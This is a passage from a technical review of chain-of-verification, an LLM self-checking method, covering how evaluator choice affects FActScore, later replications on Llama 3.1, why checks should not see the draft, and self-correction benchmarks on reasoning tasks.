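| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

Scores for identical ChatGPT biographies range from 46.5 to 71.6 depending on the evaluator. That 25-point difference is larger than CoVe's gain of 15.5 points. With the kind of evaluator used in the CoVe test (middle column), ChatGPT scores about 60, so its 71.6 in one paper can't be compared directly with CoVe's 71.4 in another.

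How a text is split into facts may affect its score as much as how those facts are judged. When Lage and Ostermann gave Gemma facts that people had split and corrected, its score for ChatGPT was 60.0, close to the human score of 58.3. The much lower score of 46.5 came from a setup in which Olmo split the text. The two setups used different biographies, so this is only weak evidence.

The order of the systems hardly changed between evaluators, apart from GPT-4 and ChatGPT swapping places at the top. This lends some support to comparisons within one paper, such as the one between CoVe's 55.9 and 71.4, where a single evaluator scored both texts.

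But the ranking of methods can depend on the reference source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked biographies against the web and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 points for methods that wrote long answers, because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. The switch to Wikipedia also moved two training methods from below the untrained model to above it. A method that shortens biographies could benefit from a Wikipedia-based score in the same way, because the less prominent details it removes may be true but missing from the article.

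Repetition can inflate scores, according to the same paper. One answer about the activist Jessie Mae Brown Beavers produced two nearly identical claims that she was a community leader, and the evaluator counted each as a separate supported fact.

### The comparison with Ever

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), published a few months after CoVe, checks each sentence before the model writes the next one. The model picks out details such as dates and jobs, writes a yes/no question about each, and answers "true", "false" or "not enough information". It then corrects or rewrites the sentence if necessary. This is meant to stop an early error from spreading, which CoVe can't do because it starts checking only after the draft is finished.

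Kang and colleagues report a FActScore of 72.9 for Ever on Llama 65B without a search engine, against 71.4 for CoVe. But they copied the CoVe figure from the original paper and scored their own biographies with ChatGPT. In Lage and Ostermann's figures, the ChatGPT evaluator scored InstructGPT's biographies 11 points higher than the Llama evaluator did, and Alpaca 65B's 9 points higher. Ever's 1.5-point lead could therefore become a deficit if the same evaluator scored both methods, so we can't tell from these figures which is better.

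Their comparisons within a single evaluator are more useful. Without search, Ever raised Llama 2 7B Chat's score from 36.8 to 46.7, the 13B version's from 40.3 to 47.5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 71.8 to 75.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most accurate of the three, gained least. When the models could look up evidence for each check, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 94.5 and the 7B model reached 76.9. Search added far more than self-checking for all three models, though all three are old.

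### A later test on Llama 3.1

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, tested CoVe as a competitor to their own method. They also worked at Meta, but shared no authors with the CoVe paper. They ran factor+revise on the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1 with four sets of requests:

- LongFact, 250 requests about specific objects and concepts.
- Fava, 141 requests for information from several sources.
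- AlpacaFact, 241 factual requests from real users.
- Biography, 181 of the requests from Min and colleagues.

They also added an instruction to give as many specific details as possible, including names, numbers and dates.

The table gives VeriScore F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The percentage in brackets is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the answer more helpful than the plain answer by Llama 3.1 70B. For the 70B model, 50% would mean no change. The 8B model's answers are also compared with the 70B model's plain answers, so the baseline for the 8B model is its own starting win rate. "Passages first" means that the model wrote its answer with ten retrieved passages in its prompt, and the answer was not checked afterwards.

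| Model and requests | Plain answer | CoVe | CoVe with retrieval | Passages first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, LongFact | 64.3 | 63.8 (39.3%) | 67.4 (31.8%) | 72.7 (41.2%) |
| 70B, Fava | 52.0 | 49.5 (33.4%) | 52.6 (23.1%) | 56.8 (37.1%) |
| 70B, AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 61.5 (33.3%) | 64.0 (28.8%) | 66.0 (43.1%) |
| 70B, Biography | 37.1 | 37.7 (31.3%) | 38.2 (29.4%) | 43.8 (49.4%) |
| 8B, LongFact | 63.1 (40.6%) | 44.1 (8.8%) | 53.5 (12.2%) | 65.9 (28.1%) |
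| 8B, Fava | 51.0 (36.5%) | 38.7 (11.0%) | 39.5 (5.3%) | 51.8 (16.8%) |
| 8B, AlpacaFact | 65.3 (26.7%) | 51.3 (15.1%) | 54.6 (12.5%) | 63.9 (18.5%) |
| 8B, Biography | 28.9 (24.2%) | 25.1 (13.3%) | 29.1 (10.2%) | 41.4 (21.3%) |

Chain-of-verification (CoVe) lowered the 70B model's F1 by up to 2.5 points on three datasets and raised it by 0.6 points on biographies. It lowered the 8B model's F1 on every dataset, by 3.8 to 19.0 points.

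Chen and colleagues explain that CoVe often produced shorter answers, with high precision but much lower recall. They publish only F1 scores for CoVe, so readers can't check the precision. The explanation is plausible because deleting claims is much more likely to lower F1 than precision. Because F1 = 2*S* / (*A* + *K*), deletion raises F1 only if the fraction of deleted claims that are correct is less than half the F1 score.

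Suppose an answer has 55 claims, 36 of them right, and *K* is 55, as it was for LongFact. Precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.65. If CoVe deletes 25 claims, 9 of which were right, 27 right claims and 3 wrong ones remain. Precision rises to 0.90, but F1 falls to 0.64 because 36% of the deleted claims were right, which is above the limit of about 33%.

The deletions in the 2023 biographies would easily have passed the same rule. Factor+revise removed about 0.5 supported facts and 3.8 unsupported ones per biography, so only about 12% of the net loss was accurate material. Llama 3.1 70B may have had fewer obvious errors to remove, or the checks may have been less selective. The researchers' instruction to include many details also made short answers a greater disadvantage, although a user who asks for details presumably wants them.

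The implementation is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues adapted an outside developer's CoVe code instead of using the original team's prompts, and that code's final prompt could partly explain the tendency to shorten answers. The 19-point drop is large enough to suggest that the 8B model sometimes failed to follow the steps at all, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened. These figures may therefore not show the best CoVe can do on Llama 3.1.

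### Adding retrieval to the checks

In the runs with retrieval, Chen and colleagues gave the model passages from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages when it answered the verification questions. Retrieval raised F1 above that of ordinary CoVe on every set for both models. With the 70B model, F1 was also 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than for the plain answers.

But putting passages in the prompt from the start worked better in all eight cases, and it needs no verification questions or rewriting. This is probably because the model can use the passages to add facts as it drafts its answer. In CoVe, the passages help it answer questions about claims already in the draft, so they can correct a wrong birthplace but are unlikely to supply details of a career that the draft left out.

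The researchers' own method, Ewe, regularly retrieves new outside passages as the model writes and pauses to check the text. If a sentence contains an error, the model rewrites it with the evidence available. On the 70B model, Ewe had the highest F1 on all four datasets, between 49.7 and 75.9. Its fact-checker uses the same claim-splitting and judging models as VeriScore, which gives it an advantage on that measure. In a small check, VeriScore matched human judgments about as well on Ewe's output as on output from ordinary retrieval, so this advantage probably doesn't fully explain Ewe's higher scores.

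### Helpfulness

With the 70B model, CoVe's answers won only 31–39% of the judge's helpfulness comparisons. Using retrieval in the checks improved the factual scores but lowered the win rate to 23–32%. CoVe reduced the 8B model's win rate from 24–41% to 9–15%.

A preference for longer answers may explain some of CoVe's low win rate. Chen and colleagues used the version of the benchmark that doesn't correct for length, because they found that the correction could confuse the effects of length with those of hallucination. The judge was a language model and may have missed factual errors that a careful reader would care about. Answers written with passages in the prompt also lost more than half of their comparisons, despite better factual scores, so a low win rate isn't unique to CoVe. But Ewe's answers won about 50% of theirs, which suggests that answers can be made more accurate without becoming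 less helpful.

Llama 3.1 was released in 2024. Searches in October 2026 found no test of CoVe on long-form answers from a model released in 2026, so CoVe's effect on biographies and reports written by current models is unknown.

### Creativity

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* that CoVe made models' output more creative. They had expected that making a model check its first answer would make its writing duller. They tested Llama models of three sizes, Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B on programming problems, and three of these five models on short stories. They gradually added restrictions to both tasks and averaged the results of three runs.

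The study distinguished two kinds of creativity. Convergent creativity means solving the task within its restrictions, such as writing a program that works without a forbidden technique. Divergent creativity means producing something unusual. The study measured it in programs as the share of techniques that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions to the same problem, and in stories as the variety of word sequences.

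Chain-of-verification (CoVe) left convergent creativity about the same and raised divergent creativity for most models. On programs, the smallest Llama gained up to about 12.5% relative to its starting score, while Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder gained 2–4%. Mistral ranged from 3% below its starting score to 2% above. On stories, the two smaller Llama models gained about 5–8% and Mistral about 2%.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that asking questions leads a model to explore more possibilities, as it can with people, but they didn't run an experiment to isolate the cause. CoVe may have shortened the stories, as it did the factual answers of Llama 3.1, and this could raise their variety score without any new ideas because shorter texts repeat fewer word sequences. The measure for programs also counts unusual techniques in solutions that don't work. Neither task tests factual accuracy, so the experiment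 can't show whether a single run of CoVe would make a text both more accurate and more original.

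## Why the checks should not see the draft

In the original tests, Llama 65B corrected its answers better when it answered the verification questions without the draft in its context. One claim behind this result is that a model answers narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. The reason to hide the draft is a separate claim, that a model tends to repeat statements already in its context.

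### Narrow questions

On the Wikidata lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues found that about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct. When the model answered a verification question about each name, about 70% of its answers were correct. The two percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared as if they were scores on the same test.

The 17% measures how well the model chose names. A typical question had about 600 correct answers, yet most of the names the model picked were wrong. A model could know nearly everyone's birthplace and still score badly if it chose names by their association with the city, as with Michael Bloomberg and New York.

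The 70% measures how well the model recalled one fact about a person the prompt already named. Since the names came from the drafts, more than four in five of these people didn't belong on the list.

Whether 70% is a good score depends on the form of the questions. If they had been yes/no questions, a model that always answered "no" would have scored 83%. But the main experiments used open questions, and a model that always answered with the city in the user's request, or always copied the draft, would have scored only about 17%, the same as the draft.

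The 70% is an average over right and wrong names, and only the answers about wrong names can expose errors. Even if the model answered correctly about every right name (17% of the total), it must have answered correctly about at least 64% of the wrong ones (the other 83%), since (0.70 − 0.17) / 0.83 is about 0.64. This assumes one question per name, about the fact that made the name right or wrong. So for most of its errors, the model could recall the fact needed to correct them.

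None of this requires hiding the draft. The joint variant also uses narrow questions, and it raised precision from 0.17 to 0.29 with the draft visible to the model.

### Why models repeat earlier text

A language model assigns each possible next piece of text a probability based on everything in its context. Most documents are internally consistent. An article that gives someone's birthplace in the first line rarely gives a different one later, so training on such articles makes a model more likely to write statements that match earlier ones. This keeps names and dates consistent in a long text, whether or not they are correct.

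Suppose a prompt contains only the question "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?", and the model gives "Boston" a probability of 0.55 and "New York" 0.35. If the context also includes a draft that lists him among politicians born in New York, the two probabilities might swap. With greedy decoding, the answer would then change from right to wrong, even though the model itself is the same. If "Boston" had started at 0.95, the draft would probably have made no difference. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that copying from the draft does the most damage when the model only weakly favors the correct answer, and the model is also likely to get such facts wrong in a draft.

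*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar explanation. A false premise or repeated wrong answers in a prompt strengthen the model's association with the wrong continuation.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would defend a wrong answer with claims that they rejected elsewhere. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

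- whether a number is prime (the right answer was always yes)
- whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college (always no)
- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 flights (always no)

A model that answers wrongly has to support its answer with a false claim, such as a made-up factorization of a prime number. The questions were too hard to answer in a single step, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%.

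The researchers then asked about each false supporting claim in a new session. GPT-4, for instance, had answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In the 2024 conference version, Zhang and colleagues added Llama 2 70B Chat, which rejected 94%.

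Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for a pattern in which the first wrong word stays in the context and the model continues with text that fits it. Asking the model to think step by step greatly reduced errors on the original questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4. But when they combined three such problems in each question, both models still got more than half of the combined questions wrong.

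These results are good evidence that earlier text can lead a model to make claims it would otherwise reject, but weaker evidence that hiding a draft improves a check. The researchers ran the checks only in new sessions, so we don't know how many false claims the models would have rejected with their first answer still in the context. They also rechecked only false claims, often with yes/no questions, so a model that always answered "no" could have scored 100%. And they designed the original questions to make a quick first answer fail, whereas most requests for a biography aren't designed that way.

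Errors may also become harder to find once later text builds on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* tested a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial analyses. The researchers planted 346 errors at the first stage, where GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them. By the fourth stage, after the wrong figures had passed through calculations and into prose, it detected 50.9%. The same could happen on a small scale in a biography, where a wrong birth year could lead to a wrong age at someone's first job. A question about the birth year would check the original error directly.

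### What the original variants show

The four tests by Dhuliawala and colleagues roughly separate the possible causes. The table shows how much each change added to the score.

| Change | Wikidata, precision | Wiki-Category, precision | MultiSpanQA, F1 | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft to joint | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +4.9 |
| Joint to two-step | +0.07 | +0.06 | no result | no result |
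| Two-step to factored | −0.04 | +0.01 | no result | no result |
| Joint to factored | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.02 | +2.9 |
| Factored to factor+revise | no result | no result | no result | +7.7 |

Comparing the joint and two-step variants is the best test of hiding the draft, because the model answers all the questions together in both. The two-step variant had higher precision on both lists. On Wikidata, it left about 17 fewer wrong names than the joint variant and two fewer right names. With so few names in the test, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison also isn't perfectly clean, because the two-step answering prompt leaves out the user's request as well as the draft and has different worked examples.

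The variants that hid the draft beat the joint variant in all six available comparisons. This consistency is more convincing than the size of the differences, though several of the comparisons share the same questions and drafts.

On Wiki-Category, moving from joint to factored added 0.07 to precision with open questions, 0.04 with yes/no questions and 0.03 with templates. If hiding the draft helps because it hides the claimed answer, it should help less when the question itself contains that answer, as yes/no questions do. The results fit this prediction, but each difference again amounts to only a few list items.

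Separating the questions from each other has much less support. The factored variant was slightly worse than the two-step one on Wikidata and 0.01 better on Wiki-Category. Perhaps the answers seldom interfered with each other, since one politician's birthplace is mostly unrelated to another's. Seeing the other questions might even have helped, by showing the model that they were all about politicians. There is no two-step result for biographies, where the facts are more closely connected and earlier answers might matter more.

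On biographies, moving from joint to factored verification added 2.9 points, less than a fifth of the total gain of 15.5. This 2.9-point gain combines the effects of hiding the draft and separating the questions, and it is small enough to be due to chance. The explicit cross-check added 7.7 points, more than any other step.

The cross-check puts the draft's claim back into the context. This is consistent with hiding the draft earlier, because the model has already answered the verification question by then. It only has to compare that answer with the claim, so it needs to see both. The draft therefore needs to be hidden only while the model recalls facts.

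### The same error under another name

Another possible weakness of the joint variant is that models may be worse at correcting errors in their own output than in other people's. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* with chat models, which process a conversation as turns marked as the user's or the model's own. He put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, kept everything else the same, and let the model continue.

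The 14 open models in the main test were not trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows the share of problems, from three sets, on which they reached the right final answer despite the planted error. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
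|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 1,313 school maths problems | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 448 maths problems with errors from real model solutions | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Tsui defines the "blind spot" as 1 minus the model's success rate at correcting errors in its own reply divided by its rate for errors in the user's message. For the school maths problems, the averages in the table give 1 − 0.18/0.88, or about 0.8. Across all models and problems, the average blind spot was 64.5%, so the models missed nearly two thirds of the errors that their results with user messages suggest they could correct. The measure leaves out errors they also failed to correct in the user's message, so 64.5% is not the share of all errors they missed.

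He attributes the blind spot to training data. In several common datasets for training chat models, the typical answer contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples, many of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which are trained on many such corrections, had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure doesn't describe today's leading models.

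*Self-Correction Bench* kept the wrong answer in the model's context in both conditions and changed only the speaker, whereas CoVe's two-step and factored variants remove the wrong answer from the context. Llama 65B, the model in the CoVe tests, wasn't a chat model and had no separate turns, so its trouble with the joint variant probably had a different cause. The result for "Wait" also shows that a model can often correct an error that remains in its context.

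The experiment may be more useful for the later steps of CoVe, which have to include the draft. Someone implementing CoVe with a chat model could put the draft in the user's message for the cross-check and the rewrite, instead of leaving it in the model's own turn.

Planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui showed small models their own errors as if the user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of 130 errors and Qwen2.5 7B corrected 5.3% of 76. By contrast, Llama 65B could correctly answer separate questions about at least 64% of the wrong names it had given in the Wikidata task. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but asking a narrower question seems to help far more than attributing the error to the user.

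*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models for a related bias and didn't find one. The models were no less likely to accept a proven correction to their own draft than a fresh model was. They were given the correction, so they didn't have to find the error or recall a fact. This is mildly reassuring about CoVe's last step, where the model has to correct its own draft using a verification answer.

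### A fresh session with the whole text

Song's Cross-Context Review, from March 2026, is closer to how people use chat applications. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 found planted errors about as well with a single review in the original session as with one in a fresh session.

Another condition in the experiment makes the results harder to explain. The reviewer worked in a fresh session but also saw the request that had produced the text. Its F1 was 23.8%, lower than the 27.1% for reviewers with the entire history. If seeing the history misled reviewers, cutting it down to the original request should have helped. Song hypothesizes that any trace of how a text was produced may bias the review.

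Language also complicates the comparison. The texts and the original sessions' reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions' reviews were in English. Claude may review better in English, but the scoring program partly matched words against a Korean answer key, so it may have missed some valid findings in English. The results also varied from run to run. The fresh sessions scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%, and the original sessions scored 25.7% and 28.6% in the two runs that Song kept.

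The larger difference from CoVe is that Song's fresh sessions hid the conversation but not the claims. For example, one planted error named OpenAI as the creator of MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, and every reviewer read that false statement. In CoVe's factored variant, the model would instead get the question "Who created MCP?" with no company named.

### Errors that a fresh context can't expose

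Hiding the draft prevents copying, but the model that wrote it still answers the verification questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* distinguishes context independence, where the reviewer can't see the conversation that produced a text, from model independence, where the reviewer is a different model. The factored variant provides only context independence.

The effect of letting the checks see the draft is easiest to see in CoVe's **miss rate**, the chance that a verification answer repeats the draft's error. A model can repeat an error because of shared ignorance, which affects both the draft and the check. It may have learned the wrong fact, or favor one wrong guess so strongly that it gives the same answer in any context. A model can also repeat an error by copying the draft, even when it is able to answer correctly.

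Let *s* be the share of errors that the model would repeat even without the draft, and *c* the chance that it copies the draft on the rest. Then:

- miss rate with the draft in context = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*
- miss rate without the draft = *s*

The table shows three constructed cases. Each draft has 100 wrong claims, and *c* is 0.4.

| Errors the model would repeat anyway | Misses with the draft | Misses without the draft | Errors caught by hiding the draft |
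|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58 | 30 | 28 |
| 60 | 76 | 60 | 16 |
| 90 | 94 | 90 | 4 |

In the first case, hiding the draft nearly halves the miss rate. In the last case, it makes little difference because the model has little correct knowledge for the draft to interfere with.

The Wikidata results allow a crude estimate of the real values of *s* and *c*. About 33% of the wrong names remained after the joint variant and 23% after the two-step one. If each remaining name counts as a miss, *s* is 0.23 and *c* is about 0.13, so shared ignorance accounts for more than two thirds of the joint variant's misses. The estimate is crude because the model can also keep or drop a name during the rewrite for reasons unrelated to the check.

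A model that copies the draft should also keep its correct claims, but the evidence for this is mixed. The joint variant kept slightly more correct names than the two-step variant on Wikidata, but fewer correct items on Wiki-Category.

Shared ignorance may cause a larger share of errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question several times. In larger models, inconsistent errors were much rarer, but consistent errors were about as common or more common. If the errors that are easy to expose disappear first, *s* will rise among those that remain, and checks that don't see the draft will catch a smaller share of them. CoVe's narrower questions may still expose some.

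*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the gaps in knowledge behind a model's wrong answer can also affect a fresh check, even when the model doesn't know whose answer it is judging. Six models judged 1,200 answers to questions about medical images, half of them right and half wrong, without being told which model had written each one. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', and a general preference for their own output could not fully explain this. The models saw the proposed answers, so this was closer to a yes/no check than to an open verification question.

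Sometimes a model has no relevant knowledge. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 could reach a verdict from memory on only about half of the claims it had to check, and it labelled the rest "Not Enough Evidence". This label is more useful than a confident guess, but CoVe's worked examples show questions followed by answers, and a model that follows that pattern will tend to answer even when it doesn't know.

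A different model could answer the questions instead, since it may not share the first model's errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that consistent errors often differ between models. Lu and colleagues found that a checking model was more likely to accept wrong solutions when its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker from another model family. But a model from another company may have learned from many of the same web pages, including their mistakes.

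### Answering the checks from documents

Answering the verification questions from documents instead of memory addresses shared ignorance more directly. In the hardest of the three constructed cases, the model would repeat 90 of 100 errors when answering from memory. If documents settled 80 of those 100 claims and the model read them correctly, 20 would still depend on memory, and at the same 90% rate the model would miss 18 of them.

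*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search for documents as they work, describes the usual procedure, in which the model drafts an answer, picks out claims, looks for evidence on each and revises the draft with citations. The procedure can't correct a claim if the right document is missing from the collection. It also roughly doubles the waiting time, and a model that has to provide citations may attach irrelevant documents to its claims.

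The prompt in *FineVerify* (2026) gives detailed instructions for such a check. The model must search for evidence on every subquestion, judge each one independently and infer nothing that the documents don't state. It may label something "not found" only after reading the full text of every document that looks relevant. If a document explicitly gives a different answer from the proposed one, the model must mark a contradiction.

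A visible claim can still affect the search. When *(Fact) Check Your Bias* prompted Llama 3.1 to lean for or against a claim, about half of the documents the model retrieved were unique to one version of the prompt, but the final verdicts shifted by only 0–4%. This suggests that hiding the draft matters less once the model has documents to read, although the verdicts might change more where the evidence is thin or one-sided.

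*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a manuscript posted in September 2026, applies this idea to engineering with a system called CoVe-RAG+. Its author, Ashly Joseph of Cisco Systems, had presented the work at a conference in August 2025.

1. It retrieves documents such as engineering standards, design files and simulation reports.
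2. The model drafts an answer from them.
3. For each claim in the draft, the model writes a verification question and answers it from the documents.
4. The system gives each answer a confidence score. If the score is too low, it retrieves more documents and the model answers again.
5. The model writes the final answer, flags claims it couldn't verify and lists its sources.

The fourth step is a sensible addition to CoVe because a doubtful answer leads to another search rather than immediate deletion. But unless the score is low, the model checks the draft against the same documents it used to write it. If one of them is an outdated standard, the draft and the check can agree on a wrong value. Joseph attributes 8% of the system's mistakes to outdated standards.

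The combined system has the best reported FActScore, at 71.4, against 60.8 for retrieval alone and 55.9 for CoVe alone. However, these are exactly the scores that Dhuliawala and colleagues reported in 2023 for biographies by Llama 65B.

| FActScore | System in Joseph's manuscript | System in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 55.9 | CoVe alone | Draft, without CoVe |
| 60.8 | Retrieval alone | Joint variant |
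| 71.4 | CoVe-RAG+ | Factor+revise |

The six precision and recall figures in the same table also appear in the 2023 tables, where they belong to various methods and tasks. Nine new measurements on engineering questions are very unlikely to match by coincidence, and Joseph doesn't explain the overlap. Without the underlying data, these figures shouldn't count as evidence that the system works.

The study also lists one of its models as "LLaMA 2 65B", but the 65B model belonged to the first Llama series, and the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters. It doesn't give the number of test questions. Its conclusion reports a 28% improvement in precision, but the precision figures show a rise of 33% over CoVe and 20% over retrieval. The 28% matches only the rise in FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4, which is also the gain that the 2023 paper reported for CoVe.

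Joseph also had five mechanical engineers rate a sample of 100 answers. They gave CoVe-RAG+ an average of 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy and CoVe alone 3.8. These ratings don't overlap with the 2023 results, but the engineers didn't rate a system that used retrieval without verification, so the ratings can't show whether the verification questions improved accuracy beyond what the retrieved documents did.

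The earlier tests of CoVe on Llama 3.1 and of Ever offer better support for retrieval, because the models gave higher-scoring answers when they could look up evidence for their checks.

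## Reasoning tasks and models that already check themselves

Dhuliawala and colleagues designed chain-of-verification to check facts, but other researchers have since tried it on mathematics, science and programming. Their results range from a doubled score on one test to clearly lower scores on others. Some of the largest gains may come more from how the tests collected answers than from the verification.

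### The objection to self-correction

CoVe without a search tool is a form of intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without outside evidence or feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models can't do this reliably for reasoning. Without outside feedback, models struggle to tell whether their reasoning is right, and their revisions often make the results worse.

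An outside signal makes the task much easier. If a program flags the wrong answers and the model revises only those, accuracy can't fall, because the correct answers stay the same, and even careless new attempts will sometimes succeed.

Samanta and colleagues tested their method, Thought-ICS, with and without telling the models which answers were wrong. In this method, the model writes its reasoning one step at a time, looks for the first wrong step, and starts again from the step before it. When the models were told which answers were wrong, the method improved on ordinary step-by-step answers by 20–40%. When they had to judge their own answers with a single check per round, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong answers but also about a third of the right ones. On average, they made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

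The most harm occurred when a model used up all its attempts without accepting an answer. In those cases, it changed 77.4% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and corrected 5.4% of the initially wrong ones. When it labeled its answer wrong but failed to identify a wrong step, the figures were 51.3% and 2.0%. Reverting to the first answer in both situations turned the overall loss into a gain. A CoVe program could similarly keep the draft when the checks are inconclusive.

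Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that self-correction can work if an answer splits into parts that are easier to check than to produce.

### A list and a proof

A model can check a list of names one name at a time. Suppose a user asks for composers born in Vienna, and the draft names Schubert, Beethoven, Schoenberg and Mozart. The model can ask where each one was born without mentioning the others. It should find that Beethoven was born in Bonn and Mozart in Salzburg. It can then delete both, and the rest of the list is still correct.

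Now suppose the user asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. The draft reads:

1. An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1.
2. The sum of the two numbers is (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) = 4*k* + 2.
3. 4*k* + 2 is divisible by 2, so the sum is even.

The algebra and conclusion are correct, but the proof fails because it uses the same *k* for both numbers, so it covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5. The model can answer a question such as "What is (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1)?" correctly and still miss the mistake. To find it, the model has to compare the second line with the original claim, and a separate prompt with a single question contains neither. Deleting the faulty line wouldn't fix the proof either, since the last line depends on it.

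Tie and colleagues give an example of this problem. A word problem states that a cake costs 6 euros, and one of the verification questions is "Is the cost of the cake confirmed to be 6 euros?" The model replies that it can't confirm the price without more information, because the price appears only in the word problem. The final answer was correct, but this check didn't contribute to it.

Tie and colleagues also classified the failures of several self-correction methods on science and mathematics questions. Faulty reasoning steps made up 32.9% of the failures and factual errors 22.0%. Only 3.5% were computation errors, which are probably the easiest to test with an isolated question.

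### CorrectBench

The cake problem comes from CorrectBench, which Tie and colleagues published in October 2025. They compared CoVe and other self-correction methods on seven tests, using about 100 items from each. The table gives the average scores of nine models, in percent. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but no verification.

| Test | Plain answer | Step by step | CoVe | Change with CoVe |
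|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.56 | 16.52 | 37.41 | +18.85 |
| AQUA (maths with answer options) | 61.23 | 60.24 | 71.12 | +9.89 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.46 | 91.96 | 92.23 | +5.77 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.71 | 60.10 | 76.96 | +4.25 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 75.12 | 72.59 | 79.30 | +4.18 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 80.76 | 83.29 | 83.04 | +2.28 |
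| CommonsenseQA | 79.96 | 78.03 | 78.54 | −1.42 |

CoVe raised the average on six of the seven tests, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. But on GSM8K and HotpotQA, asking the model to reason step by step worked about as well.

The averages also combine very different results across models. On GSM8K, two of the nine models, GPT-3.5 and QwQ-32B, account for nearly nine tenths of the total gain, and the other seven gained less than one point on average. On CommonsenseQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gained 8 to 12 points, while five of the six open models lost between 1 and 16 points. With about 100 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points, and the main results have no error bars.

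On three of the tests, Tie and colleagues also counted how often CoVe corrected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and how often it replaced right answers with wrong ones. The last column of the table applies these rates to Claude's scores without CoVe.

| Test | Plain score | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 |
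| AQUA | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 |

CoVe fixed a larger share of the wrong answers on HotpotQA than on GPQA, but it had far fewer to fix. The tiny gain on HotpotQA fits the earlier break-even rule. Claude started with about 7.5 right answers for every wrong one, and CoVe was 7.8 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, so it fixed only slightly more answers than it spoiled. In the main results, Claude also gained little on HotpotQA (0.2 points), but it gained 10.9 points on GPQA instead of 18.8, so the two analyses probably used different samples.

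It isn't clear which variant of CoVe the researchers ran. Their answering prompt tells the model to make sure its answer "is not influenced by any previous responses", which would be unnecessary if the prompt contained no earlier responses. One of their tables lists one model call per problem for CoVe, which doesn't fit a method with four different prompts. But in the cake example, the model evidently couldn't see the problem when it answered.

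### The gain on GPQA

The GPQA result needs a closer look because the plain answers averaged 18.56%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Six of the nine models scored below 25%, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.5%. Random guessing on 100 questions would almost never produce a score that low.

Samanta and colleagues also tested CoVe on their own set of 100 GPQA questions. Three of their models appear in CorrectBench too. Each cell below gives the scores before and after CoVe.

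| Model | CorrectBench | Samanta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.5 → 36.2 | 26 → 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 → 15.4 | 21 → 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.6 → 39.1 | 53 → 46 |

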